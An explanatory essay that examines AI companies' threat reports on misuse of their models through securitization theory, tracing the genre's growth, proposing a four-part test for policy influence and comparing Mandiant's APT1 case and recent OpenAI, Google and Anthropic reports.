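# AI Company Threat Reports as Securitizing Speech Acts in Technology Policy

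## What are AI company threat reports, and what does securitization mean?

An AI company threat report describes how people misused the company's AI model, who the company believes they were and how it responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish such reports, and Microsoft helped start the practice in February 2024. The reports cover hackers who work for governments, fraudsters, propagandists and, more recently, companies that copy a model's answers to train their own models.

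Securitization, a term from international relations, is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars have applied it to migration, climate change and, more recently, AI. If the term fits threat reports, publishing one is a political act as well as a way to share findings, and it may help bring about export restrictions, narrower access to models or new public fears, whether or not the report is accurate.

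Both sides appear in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that produced comments and cartoons against American data centres and tariffs. Their operators were probably in China. OpenAI wrote that the targeting was significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion" but because Chinese operators were testing messages against AI infrastructure. The company called this infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and said that economic growth and democratic AI more broadly also depend on it.

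Part of this is factual, and the facts make the campaign look minor. Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far propaganda travels beyond the accounts that start it, which Ben Nimmo devised before he became an investigator at the company. The rest is a call for vigilance. OpenAI tied a very small campaign to something very large, and at the end of the report it asked industry, governments, civil society and the public to "remain alert". More facts about the accounts would not settle whether a campaign almost nobody noticed deserves so much concern. One can accept all the facts and still doubt that it does, or reply that a warning is most useful before a campaign succeeds.

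### How the genre grew

The first reports, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), came out on 14 February 2024. They covered the same five state-affiliated hacking groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 hostile groups, recognised activity from infrastructure it already associated with the five. It passed the information to OpenAI, which closed the groups' accounts.

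The hackers had used the models to translate technical papers, look for errors in code, read up on satellite communications and draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. OpenAI judged that its model offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of public tools without AI, and Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attack. Microsoft said it was publishing anyway to expose early moves by well-known groups and to tell other defenders how it was countering them. It also announced principles for its own conduct and linked them to the October 2023 White House executive order on AI. The genre thus included policy from the start, alongside findings that neither company presented as dramatic.

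OpenAI turned the exercise into a series. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published that May, covered attempts to sway public opinion by people who conceal who they are. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October, in a year of many elections. By the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), a collection of eight case studies, OpenAI was describing itself as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. It published more collections after that, and in the second half of 2026 it also published shorter pieces on one or two cases. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank with a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, described fake journalists and another fake think tank.

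In January 2025, Google also published a study of how government-backed groups used its assistant Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) said that, despite some headlines, the picture was "not quite as bad as it could be" because the groups mostly wanted help with research and writing. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new phase of abuse and described malicious software that calls on an AI model while it runs. But as of February's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group had still seen no government-backed group achieve a breakthrough that would fundamentally alter the threat landscape.

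Anthropic has published threat reports since March 2025. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) opened with the case of a criminal who used the company's coding agent to break into networks, steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine months and seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. In a more statistical report, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

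The companies' estimates of the danger rose over this period. OpenAI's estimate in 2024 was "limited, incremental", while in September 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Some of the change must be due to the models, which improved enormously in between. Even so, Anthropic's newest and strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, were involved in only one of the September cases.

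That one case involved distillation, the latest addition to the genre. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The technique is common and has legitimate uses, and Google offers customers a service for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term "distillation attack" for distillation from Gemini without permission, in breach of Google's terms. Anthropic's term is "illicit distillation", and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, uses "adversarial distillation".

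### The parts of a report

AI company threat reports have no standard template, but a single case can illustrate their usual parts. In its February 2025 collection, OpenAI named a group of ChatGPT accounts "Peer Review" and described the case under four main headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact.

The actor heading gives the attribution, meaning the judgement about who was behind the activity. OpenAI wrote that the operators "likely originated in China". It based this mostly on their habits: they wrote to the model in Chinese, kept mainland business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. Such evidence can point to a country without identifying a person or an institution, and OpenAI tends to acknowledge this. For example, OpenAI wrote in the June 2026 report that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation" for the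 tariff campaign.

The Peer Review operators researched American think tanks and foreign politicians, had the model translate screenshots (some of them announcements of Uyghur rights protests), generated comments about dissident organisations, and worked on code and sales material for a tool that monitors social media. According to the sales material, the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. OpenAI could not verify this and did not know whether anyone had used the tool. The code mostly listed a Meta model, not one of OpenAI's, as the tool's engine. OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require information from others, including those who run open models such as Meta's.

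A developer can read what a user types into its model but sees little of what the user does next. Two years into OpenAI's series of threat reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) drew the general lesson that abusers combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models at different stages of one operation.

The company's response usually begins with a ban. It may also change its product and warn others. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic started work on a classifier, an automatic filter for that kind of activity, and gave technical indicators to partners. Some reports also print or pass on indicators of compromise, technical traces such as addresses or file signatures that let others check for the same intruder. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI noticed that users with possible links to North Korea were debugging code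 that contained unknown web addresses for malicious files. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files reliably. Outsiders can test traces like these, but they can't check what users typed because only the company holds that record.

Anthropic has added features of its own. In its September 2026 report, it gives each group a code (GTG-20006, for instance, is a Russian espionage operation). It also tries to estimate uplift in speed, scale and depth, meaning how much more the group achieved with AI than it would have without it. Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse, so they show what misuse can look like but not how common it is.

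The reports also include a lesson for policy, which contains most of their calls for action. Anthropic concluded from the extortion case that the world may need new frameworks for evaluating cyber threats. OpenAI began its February 2025 report with its Economic Blueprint, a policy programme from the month before, and the need to protect "democratic AI" from authoritarian regimes. OpenAI's distillation report has a section called "Why this matters" between the attribution and the account of the company's response.

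### Who reads them

The companies name the audiences their reports are meant to help. OpenAI says it aims to support American and allied governments and industry, Google says it aims to arm defenders, and Anthropic says it aims to help other developers and better inform governments and civil society.

OpenAI's report on data centres became material for a policy argument in under a week, although the posts it described had hardly any readers. Nimmo briefed reporters on the report, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), published on 10 June, included his caution that the Chinese operation had not created the debate. On 12 June, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in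 the argument over data centres. On 15 June, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a policy brief, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), which opens by presenting OpenAI's findings as a case of nations using deception to stop their rivals from building AI. Lawyers read threat reports too. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya summarised the analysis of the 832 banned accounts in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

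### What securitization theory says

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars at the time disagreed about whether "security" should cover only military matters or also areas such as the economy and the environment. The three looked at what people do when they call something a matter of security, rather than trying to settle the disagreement with a better list of threats.

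The idea builds on the work of J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher whose lectures were published as *How to Do Things with Words* in 1962. Austin pointed out that some utterances, called speech acts, perform an action instead of describing something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise by saying so, and the same goes for placing a bet or naming a ship. Speech acts can misfire if the circumstances are wrong. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against the hull and shouts a name has not named the ship. Wæver applied this idea to politics. When a minister declares something a matter of national security, the declaration is itself a claim to a special right to deal with it.

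A securitizing actor claims that something faces an existential threat, meaning a danger to its survival. The actor is usually a government, though a party, pressure group or company may try. The thing in danger is called the referent object, and is traditionally a state or nation. Buzan and his colleagues thought that firms seldom work as referent objects, because people in a market economy expect firms to come and go. A company that uses a threat report to object to a rival copying its model has a commercial grievance, but if it describes the same copying as a danger to America's technological lead, the referent object becomes the kind of thing governments are used to defending.

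The actor also asks for exceptional measures, or builds a case for them. These are steps, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the ordinary rules of politics would not allow. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, who may be legislators, officials, allied governments or the public. Presenting something as an existential threat is only a securitizing move, and the issue becomes securitized once the audience accepts that presentation. For Buzan and his colleagues, the claim must win enough support to make emergency measures possible, but the measures don't have to follow.

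By this standard the data-centre report is at most a piece of a move. It has a hostile operator, a referent object and an audience, but OpenAI described a campaign that failed and asked for nothing more exceptional than alertness. (Its analysts know the vocabulary, incidentally. In the same report OpenAI wrote that a Chinese five-year plan had "securitized" the strategic minerals industry.)

In American technology policy, the stronger measures include export controls and the Entity List. Export controls are government rules on which goods, software or technology may go to which foreign countries, companies or people. The Commerce Department runs most of the American controls on civilian technology with military uses, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Entity List is the department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive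 controlled American goods or technology. For many of these organisations, officials refuse licences by default. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has been on the list since 2019. Both measures rest on existing law, so it is debatable how exceptional they are.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a danger is securitized when someone's portrayal of it has persuaded people, whether or not the danger is real. Calling a threat securitized therefore doesn't imply that somebody invented or inflated it, though it can sound that way. Buzan and his colleagues remarked that in the Netherlands the word "dikes" invokes urgency and priority much as "defence" does elsewhere, and this doesn't make the North Sea any less dangerous. There are also grave dangers that no audience ever accepts as matters of security. Buzan and his colleagues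 generally preferred to move issues out of security language and back into ordinary politics, which they called desecuritization, because emergency treatment cuts argument short. This preference is about how to handle a threat, so one can hold it even when the threat is genuine.

### Threats and risks

Plenty of security talk involves no emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of framing AI as a security matter, using a scheme that other researchers developed for climate policy. Threat-based framing names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures. Risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an adversary, and supports precaution within ordinary regulation. Normal politics falls outside both framings, and there people weigh an issue against other goods and compromise.

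Suppose a company finds that its model writes convincing phishing emails. The same finding could fit either a threat-based or a risk-based framing. In a threat-based framing, the hackers of a named state have a new weapon, and the government must keep it from them. In a risk-based framing, anyone can now easily produce fluent text, so developers and email providers should tighten their checks.

To see which framing prevails in the United States, the two researchers collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations or experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, or themes, some taken from the theory and others added after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

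The code "security" occurred most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255). The researchers say that "risk" also appears in threat-based passages, so its three-to-one lead over "threat" doesn't mean that risk-based framing is three times as common. Long documents also contribute more to the totals, and the collection runs from a one-sentence statement on extinction to a book-length essay. It is more informative to look at which codes appear together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

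Comparisons between single documents are better still, because the researchers report each framing as a share of all the codings in a text. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Microsoft invoked in its first threat report, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34 and 10.67 per cent, and China came up 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each institution's purpose. They had too little material to tell whether it also depends on which president is in office. Two of the 25 texts used neither framing and treated AI as normal politics.

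The technical organisations mostly had a different referent object, humanity as a whole, and called for cooperation between countries. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an exception, arguing that the "free world" needs protection from rivals such as China.

The researchers conclude that governments should manage risks rather than identify threats, and should over time bring AI into conventional policymaking, because this makes lasting and cooperative policy more likely. They concede that risk-based framing can leave people with a vague and permanent sense of insecurity, and that a measure against a national adversary can benefit everyone. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, for example, the same protections would keep out criminals. The recommendation rests more on earlier writing about securitization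 than on the counts, which measure how people wrote about AI and not the policies that resulted.

The two researchers name no company threat reports among their texts. Such reports would have fitted their criteria well enough, since they come through official channels from organisations with the standing to shape debate, and OpenAI had published three by the time the article was submitted to the journal in November 2024. AI developers appear in the study chiefly as firms that states may restrict or order to improve their security, and hardly ever as securitizing actors. The study's numbers therefore can't be applied to the companies' reports. Its distinction between threat and risk can be, but with some caution, because a commission writing about AI in general can choose whether to bring in an adversary, while a report on banned accounts has one from the start, often under the heading "Actor".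 Such a report will look threat-based on that indicator however calm its wording.

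## How would one tell whether a company's report securitized an issue?

Wording alone can't settle the question, and the theory is hard to apply to companies because Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, mostly had state leaders in mind. A minister who declares a threat can often act on it the same week by sending troops, drafting a bill or signing an order. OpenAI can close accounts and change its products, but it can't pass a law, charge a hacker or refuse an export licence. A company's report can change things beyond the company's products only through other people, so one has to find out who they were and why they acted.

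### How a company can speak about security

In "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005), the political scientist Thierry Balzacq objected that the Copenhagen School treated security too much like the naming of a ship, where saying the right words in the right setting is enough. He thought it was closer to persuasion, with success depending on the audience, the context and the power of the speaker. Officials in Washington will be more receptive to a warning about Chinese hackers a month after a big break-in than in a quiet year, and more receptive if they already trust the speaker. Balzacq also separated moral support, which may come from the public, from formal support, such as a vote in parliament. A company could easily win the first without the second. The central role of the audience is one of three core assumptions in the volume of case studies that Balzacq later edited.

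In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum studied a field in which companies and engineers make many of the claims about security. In 1998 the Copenhagen School had dismissed hacking as an attempted securitization with no effects on other security issues. By 2009 the United States had a presidential strategy for securing cyberspace and NATO had backed a cyber defence centre in Estonia, which Hansen and Nissenbaum took as signs that the securitization had succeeded. They described three ways in which people argue that cyber security should be treated as a security issue.

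Hypersecuritization means warning of a chain of disasters. In 1996, for example, the think tank RAND ran an exercise in which banks were looted, planes and trains crashed, and airbases lost power. Nothing on that scale had ever happened, so such warnings can be called exaggerated, but they are also risky to ignore. Everyday security practices draw on ordinary people's experience. Someone who has been a victim of online credit card fraud, for instance, finds it easier to believe that banks could be looted. Technification means presenting a political judgement as a technical matter that only experts can settle, which lets experts raise an alarm while seeming to stand outside politics.

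OpenAI's report on the data-centre campaign, whose cartoons almost nobody saw, falls far short of hypersecuritization. Technification describes the genre much better, because officials and journalists depend on the developer's account of what users typed. Readers who must rely on the company for the facts may also accept its interpretation of them. A company is well placed to find that somebody in China probably ran an account, but whether the account endangers American technological leadership is a political judgement on which an OpenAI analyst has no special authority.

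A report with a sober tone can still securitize an issue. Hansen and Nissenbaum warned that handing an issue to engineers can take it out of public argument without returning it to ordinary politics. In *Marketing Security Matters*, Leander studied the "decidedly sober" web marketing of Control Risks, a commercial security company, and argued that such marketing entrenches securitizations without spectacular fear-mongering.

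But an expert's standing is often not enough to convince others of who carried out an attack. In 2007, attacks took down the websites of Estonia's president, parliament, two largest banks and news media after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Estonian officials blamed Russia, and *The New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. But nobody could trace the attacks to an official Russian source, and they did not affect the systems that run electricity or traffic. NATO sent experts and adopted a cyber defence policy within about a year, but Estonia could not persuade its allies that the alliance's mutual defence clause applied. Hansen and Nissenbaum counted this as a partly successful securitization.

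### What counts as success

Buzan and his colleagues gave more than one answer. A page after saying that emergency measures need not follow, they made emergency action and the breaking of rules part of the definition. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, pointed out the tension and proposed a definition based on what people do. For Rita Floyd, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, when that person (or someone under their instructions) then changes their behaviour, and when they justify the change by the threat they had identified. "Success" means only that the process is complete. The measure may be useless against the threat, or mainly benefit those who took it. (When securitization is morally justified is a separate matter, on which Floyd has a theory too.)

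Floyd does not require the measure to be extraordinary or the threat to be existential. This helps in technology policy, where officials mostly work through existing law. Even scholars who insist on exceptional measures might accept some measures taken under existing law, since Floyd says the exception in liberal democracies can be a new law, new emergency powers, or existing security machinery applied to a problem it has not dealt with before. Putting an AI developer on a list that officials once used for arms dealers might be an exception of the third kind.

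Floyd is stricter, reserving the term "securitizing actor" for people who can act on the threat themselves or order others to. Anyone else who talks of threats is making a "securitizing request". Her later article, *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, applies this to arms firms, which ask governments to securitize, sometimes very likely just to sell their products and sometimes because they see a real threat. AI companies are in much the same position when they want something from the US government. But a company meets all of Floyd's conditions without any government involvement if it warns of a threat and then, for that reason, blocks a group of users from its own model.

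### A test in four parts

Floyd's conditions suit an actor who carries out its own warnings. A company that needs a government to act requires a further link, from the company to the official, and here Balzacq's attention to power is useful. Together they suggest four conditions:

1. The text makes a securitizing move.
2. An audience with power accepts it.
3. A measure changes.
4. The report helped cause the change.

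To pass the first test, a report must describe a danger to something the audience values and argue that the danger calls for unusual action. A list of banned accounts and harmful web addresses would fail. On the Copenhagen School's stricter reading, the danger must also threaten survival, so many company reports that pass on Floyd's reading will fail.

The second condition requires that the people who accept the claim be able to act on it. They should also adopt it as their own, for instance in a committee report or the preamble to a rule. Press coverage isn't enough. This departs from Floyd, who gives the audience no deciding role and defines it as whoever the speaker addresses, either the aggressor being warned or the people being promised protection. But she sees great merit in studying how a pressure group's request ends up on a government's agenda, which is roughly what the second condition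 covers.

Testing the third condition requires a date and a comparison of the rules before and after it. A hearing or an angry speech doesn't count as a change in the rules. Officials must also cite the threat to justify the new measure; otherwise it may have nothing to do with security.

A report can meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth. Mark Salter treats new executive powers as proof that securitization succeeded, but Floyd objects that officials might have adopted the same policy anyway. She proposes looking at how officials justified the measure. This can link the measure to the threat, but not to a particular company's report, since officials can learn of the same threat from their own intelligence agencies.

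### Tracing the cause

Political scientists deal with this kind of problem by process tracing. They reconstruct the steps between a supposed cause and its outcome, and ask what evidence each step would have left. If a threat report led to an export rule, someone who helped draft the rule should have known about the report before finishing the draft. Drafts, testimony, calendars and interviews may show whether they did.

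If a report led to a rule, the rule must have come after the report, or at least after officials knew what was in it. Methodologists call this a hoop test. Failing it disproves the claim, but passing it adds almost no support, because many other things also happened before the rule. A memo in which an official admits that the report changed her mind would be a "smoking gun". It would nearly settle the matter, but the lack of such a memo means little, because officials rarely write them.

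In general, the weight of a piece of evidence E depends on how much more likely it is under the hypothesis H, that the report contributed, than under a rival explanation R:

P(E | H) / P(E | R)

Suppose officials quote the report when they announce the rule. They might do so with a probability of 80 per cent if the report had influenced them, and 60 per cent if they had already written the rule and wanted something to quote. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.33, so someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should end up at 57 per cent for the first. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a quotation in a government document is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

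A company's exclusive data can make its report's influence on policy easier to trace. If a detail that only the company could have known appears in a government draft, it came from the company, though perhaps through a private briefing rather than the published report. Even then, the detail shows only that officials had the information, which they may have received after making up their minds.

Other explanations for a measure need as much scrutiny as the report's influence. Officials may have already decided on the measure, or one event, such as a large theft, may have prompted both the report and the measure. The company may also have timed its report to a decision it knew was coming, in which case the measure helped to cause the report. One test is to ask whether the same measure would have come at the same time and in the same form if the company had published nothing. If it would have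 come a year later, the report still had an effect. For American controls on AI chips, any answer must first take into account that the controls predate the first AI company threat report.

### Mandiant's report on Unit 61398

The best-known forerunner of the AI companies' reports is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Mandiant, an American firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, accused a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, Unit 61398, of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. Like OpenAI or Anthropic, Mandiant had evidence that outsiders lacked, and it cited its "unique vantage point responding to victims". In more than 97 per cent of the 1,905 logins it had observed, the intruders used Shanghai IP addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant traced them to four networks, two of which served the district where the unit had a 12-storey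 building.

Mandiant acknowledged one other "unlikely possibility", that a secret organisation with the same skills and mission was working right outside the unit's gates. As recently as 2010, it had written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved. The company also released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, as Mcwhorter (2013) announced in the headline of *Mandiant Exposes APT1*. Its paying customers already had them, and everyone else could use them with one of its free products. The release therefore helped defenders and was also good advertising.

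Mandiant's report makes a securitizing move on Floyd's definition of a threat but not on the stricter reading, because stolen blueprints and price lists, however many, don't obviously threaten a country's survival. Mandiant wrote that it was "time to acknowledge the threat is originating in China", and that without a firm link to China observers could dismiss the thefts as peripheral to national security. It asked for no particular law or sanction, but it opened the report with an October 2011 statement by Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, who called Chinese economic espionage "intolerable" and said that America and its allies had an obligation to confront Beijing. Mandiant placed a denial by the Chinese Defence Ministry beneath it. Quoting Rogers let the firm put a call for strong measures on the first page without making the call itself.

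Powerful people accepted the claim, but it's hard to say when. The quotation shows that Rogers was already persuaded by 2013. The executive branch publicly accepted it that year. According to a University of Southern California database of US–China exchanges, the Obama administration decided in 2013 to confront China openly over hacking. The Pentagon's own report that year accused the Chinese of hacking American defence contractors, according to a later Air & Space Forces Magazine article, *US Charges Chinese Military with Cyber Espionage*. China rejected the accusation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* quoted an embassy spokesman who did not know how the evidence "can be tenable".

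A measure followed in May 2014, when a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. The victims included U.S. Steel, Alcoa, the nuclear firm Westinghouse and a steelworkers' union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014) announced the first such charges against "known state actors". Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. At the press conference, recorded in the department's *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks* (2014), Carlin came close to stating Floyd's formula. He said his division's job was to use "every legal tool available" against threats to the country, and he identified Unit 61398 as the threat and the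 indictment as that day's tool.

It is less clear that the indictment was exceptional. The charges rested on existing criminal law, though nobody had used it in this way before. In the department's press release, Carlin promised to treat state-sponsored thieves like any other transnational criminal organisation, which is closer to ordinary policing than to emergency politics. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. That agreement looks more like desecuritization, since it moved part of the dispute into diplomacy and did not cover ordinary spying. In Floyd's terms, the United States had already acted on its warning, and China, the target of that warning, had now responded.

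The case for Mandiant weakens at the fourth condition. The order of events fits, and the indictment named the unit that Mandiant had named. It also identified one defendant, Wang Dong, as "UglyGorilla", one of three online personas that Mandiant had exposed. This doesn't prove that the report influenced the indictment, because the FBI had investigated the same intruders and could have found the name itself. In its press release, the Justice Department credited the FBI and didn't mention Mandiant. Some of the thefts it described dated from 2008 and 2010. The department had also set up a network of prosecutors for national security cases involving hacking in 2012, the year before Mandiant published.

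So an indictment of Chinese hackers would probably have come without the report. Mandiant's most likely contribution was to make the public accusation easier. Its report used no classified information, so officials could discuss Unit 61398 without revealing what their own agencies knew. That may have affected the timing of the charges or the choice of unit, but showing this would require records or interviews from inside the department. The link to the 2015 agreement is weaker still, because the indictment, the theft of millions of American government personnel records and a new sanctions programme for hacking all came in between. The administration was preparing to use those sanctions against Chinese companies shortly before Xi's visit.

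### Objections to the test

One objection is that securitization theory can fit any outcome, since a warning counts as successful if a measure follows and as a failed move if none does. Loose methods make this worse. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* faults a range of well-known studies for neither discussing their methods nor following a standard one. The remedy is to state beforehand what would count as a failure on each condition and to report the failures. A report can fail this test, and Mandiant's is unproven on the most important condition. The first two conditions still require some judgement, and careful readers could disagree about whether the quotation from Rogers amounts to a call for action.

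The security scholar Jef Huysmans thinks that looking for one decisive act misses how security often grows through routine procedures, which he calls "little security nothings". In technology policy, these could be an extra question on a licence form or a cloud company's new check on foreign customers. Each would attract little attention, and nobody may ever cite a threat report to justify it. Wæver replied by asking how Huysmans could recognise these new forms as security if the usual form no longer defines it. Floyd takes a middle position that keeps a decisive moment, when someone changes their behaviour in response to the threat, but allows the change to be ordinary. On her approach, the third condition can include small measures. It will still miss gradual change that nobody explains, so it probably understates the influence of a long series of reports, each of which makes the next a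 little more normal.

The audience is also hard to identify. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* ranks it first among the parts of the theory that still need work, and scholars have used the word for electorates, parliaments and bodies of experts. Floyd denies that an audience's consent decides anything. She notes that during the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic, many people in the affected parts of West Africa opposed the emergency measures meant to save them, but the measures continued.

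For a company's report, one can avoid much of the difficulty of identifying the audience by starting from the measure and working back to whoever had to approve it. An entry on the Entity List requires approval from officials in the Commerce Department and the agencies that vote with it, a statute requires approval from Congress, and a ban on a group of users may require approval only from the company's own executives. Different audiences can also respond differently to the same claim, as in 2007, when newspaper editors accepted that Estonia was at war but NATO did not.

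## How do the reports describe state actors and their techniques?

The three companies describe hostile groups differently, and four of their reports are recent and detailed enough to compare. OpenAI published seven case studies on hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda in October 2025, and seven more in February 2026, mostly on fraud and propaganda and none on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report is mainly about hacking and draws on Mandiant's work for victims of break-ins as well as on what the group saw in Gemini. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the longest of the four and covers subjects from fake dating apps to guided rockets.

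| | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Often only a language or likely country; some users "apparently linked" to Chinese government entities | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement; the Russian network Rybar; fraudsters in Cambodia | Numbered groups, many with a country attached; a criminal group, TeamPCP | Code numbers; some named companies and state bodies; no names in the biology cases |
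| Certainty | "Likely", "appears"; no attribution of its own for the Korean-language accounts | "Likely", "very likely"; several claims it could not verify | "Suspected", "likely"; high confidence that AI helped with one attack tool | Low, medium or high confidence in some cases, "consistent with" in others |
| What is in danger | Ordinary people and "democratic AI" | Chinese dissidents, Japan's prime minister, victims of fraud | Companies' networks and the AI software they use | Governments, dissidents and companies; in biology, possibly the public at large |
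| How new the technique is | Old methods with AI added | AI combined with "more traditional tools" | "Industrial-scale" use, and a first attack tool for an unknown software flaw that AI probably helped develop | Familiar attacks that need far less labour |
| Response asked for | "Common-sense rules"; sharing between companies | Awareness in the industry and society | Security standards for the industry | Better protection of AI accounts; checks on who uses the models for advanced biology |

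### Names

Google bought Mandiant in 2022, and Google's names for hacking groups continue the series that began with APT1. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat" and usually means a hacking team that works for a government. A UNC number marks a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet matched to a known group. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the word "nexus" to tie many of these groups to a country, as in "PRC-nexus" for the People's Republic of China. This is a weaker claim than "government-backed", which it used in February for an Iranian and a North Korean group. A nexus could be an army unit, a contractor or a freelancer hoping to sell to either, so readers can't tell from the word who gave the orders.

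OpenAI often gives propaganda campaigns punning names. "No Bell" was a probably Russian account that recommended Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to annoy Donald Trump's team. "Trolling Stone" pestered the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* over its coverage of an alleged cult leader. OpenAI doesn't present Trolling Stone as a danger to a nation's survival, and the name would make that hard to do.

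Anthropic's code numbers seem to sort groups partly by country. Every China-based group in the September report has a code that starts with 1, including a municipal police unit, the studio behind the fake dating apps and the technology company Alibaba. Codes for suspected Russian spies mostly start with 2, and those for Russian-speaking thieves start with 5. This may only be a filing system, but it puts a commercial fraud and a state security bureau in the same Chinese series, and a hurried reader could take them for parts of one campaign.

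A report's description can also suggest state involvement where the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. The group scouted foreign government networks and ran automated agents that collected public military documents of the kind a state would want. According to Anthropic, it also took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but later in the same case study Anthropic says the group's hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims inside China. Anthropic does not say that the students worked for the state. The facts would also fit ambitious young hackers building a portfolio to show an employer that works for the state.

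### Degrees of certainty

OpenAI handled the Korean-language accounts with restraint. The accounts' language, working hours and interests matched a report by the security company Trellix on phishing aimed at South Korean diplomatic missions, and fitted what researchers know about North Korean hackers. OpenAI listed the overlaps but wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". In the same report, it withdrew an earlier rating of a Russian propaganda operation because the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers had shown that the operation's "partnerships" with British websites were probably fictional.

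In February, OpenAI made a much bolder attribution from a single ChatGPT account, concluding that Chinese law enforcement appeared to be running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. The user had asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was evidently the same campaign. Other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, papers forged to look like they came from an American county court, and operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

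The operation was probably real and large, though most of its posts reached almost nobody. OpenAI admitted that it could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims, but its investigators found some of what the user described: a rare hashtag against Takaichi, fake obituaries for a dissident who was still alive, and batches of accounts impersonating another dissident. Status reports call for caution because people write them to impress their superiors. But the user also recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, under 0.3 per cent, had drawn over 300 shares or comments, and someone inventing successes would hardly have included that figure.

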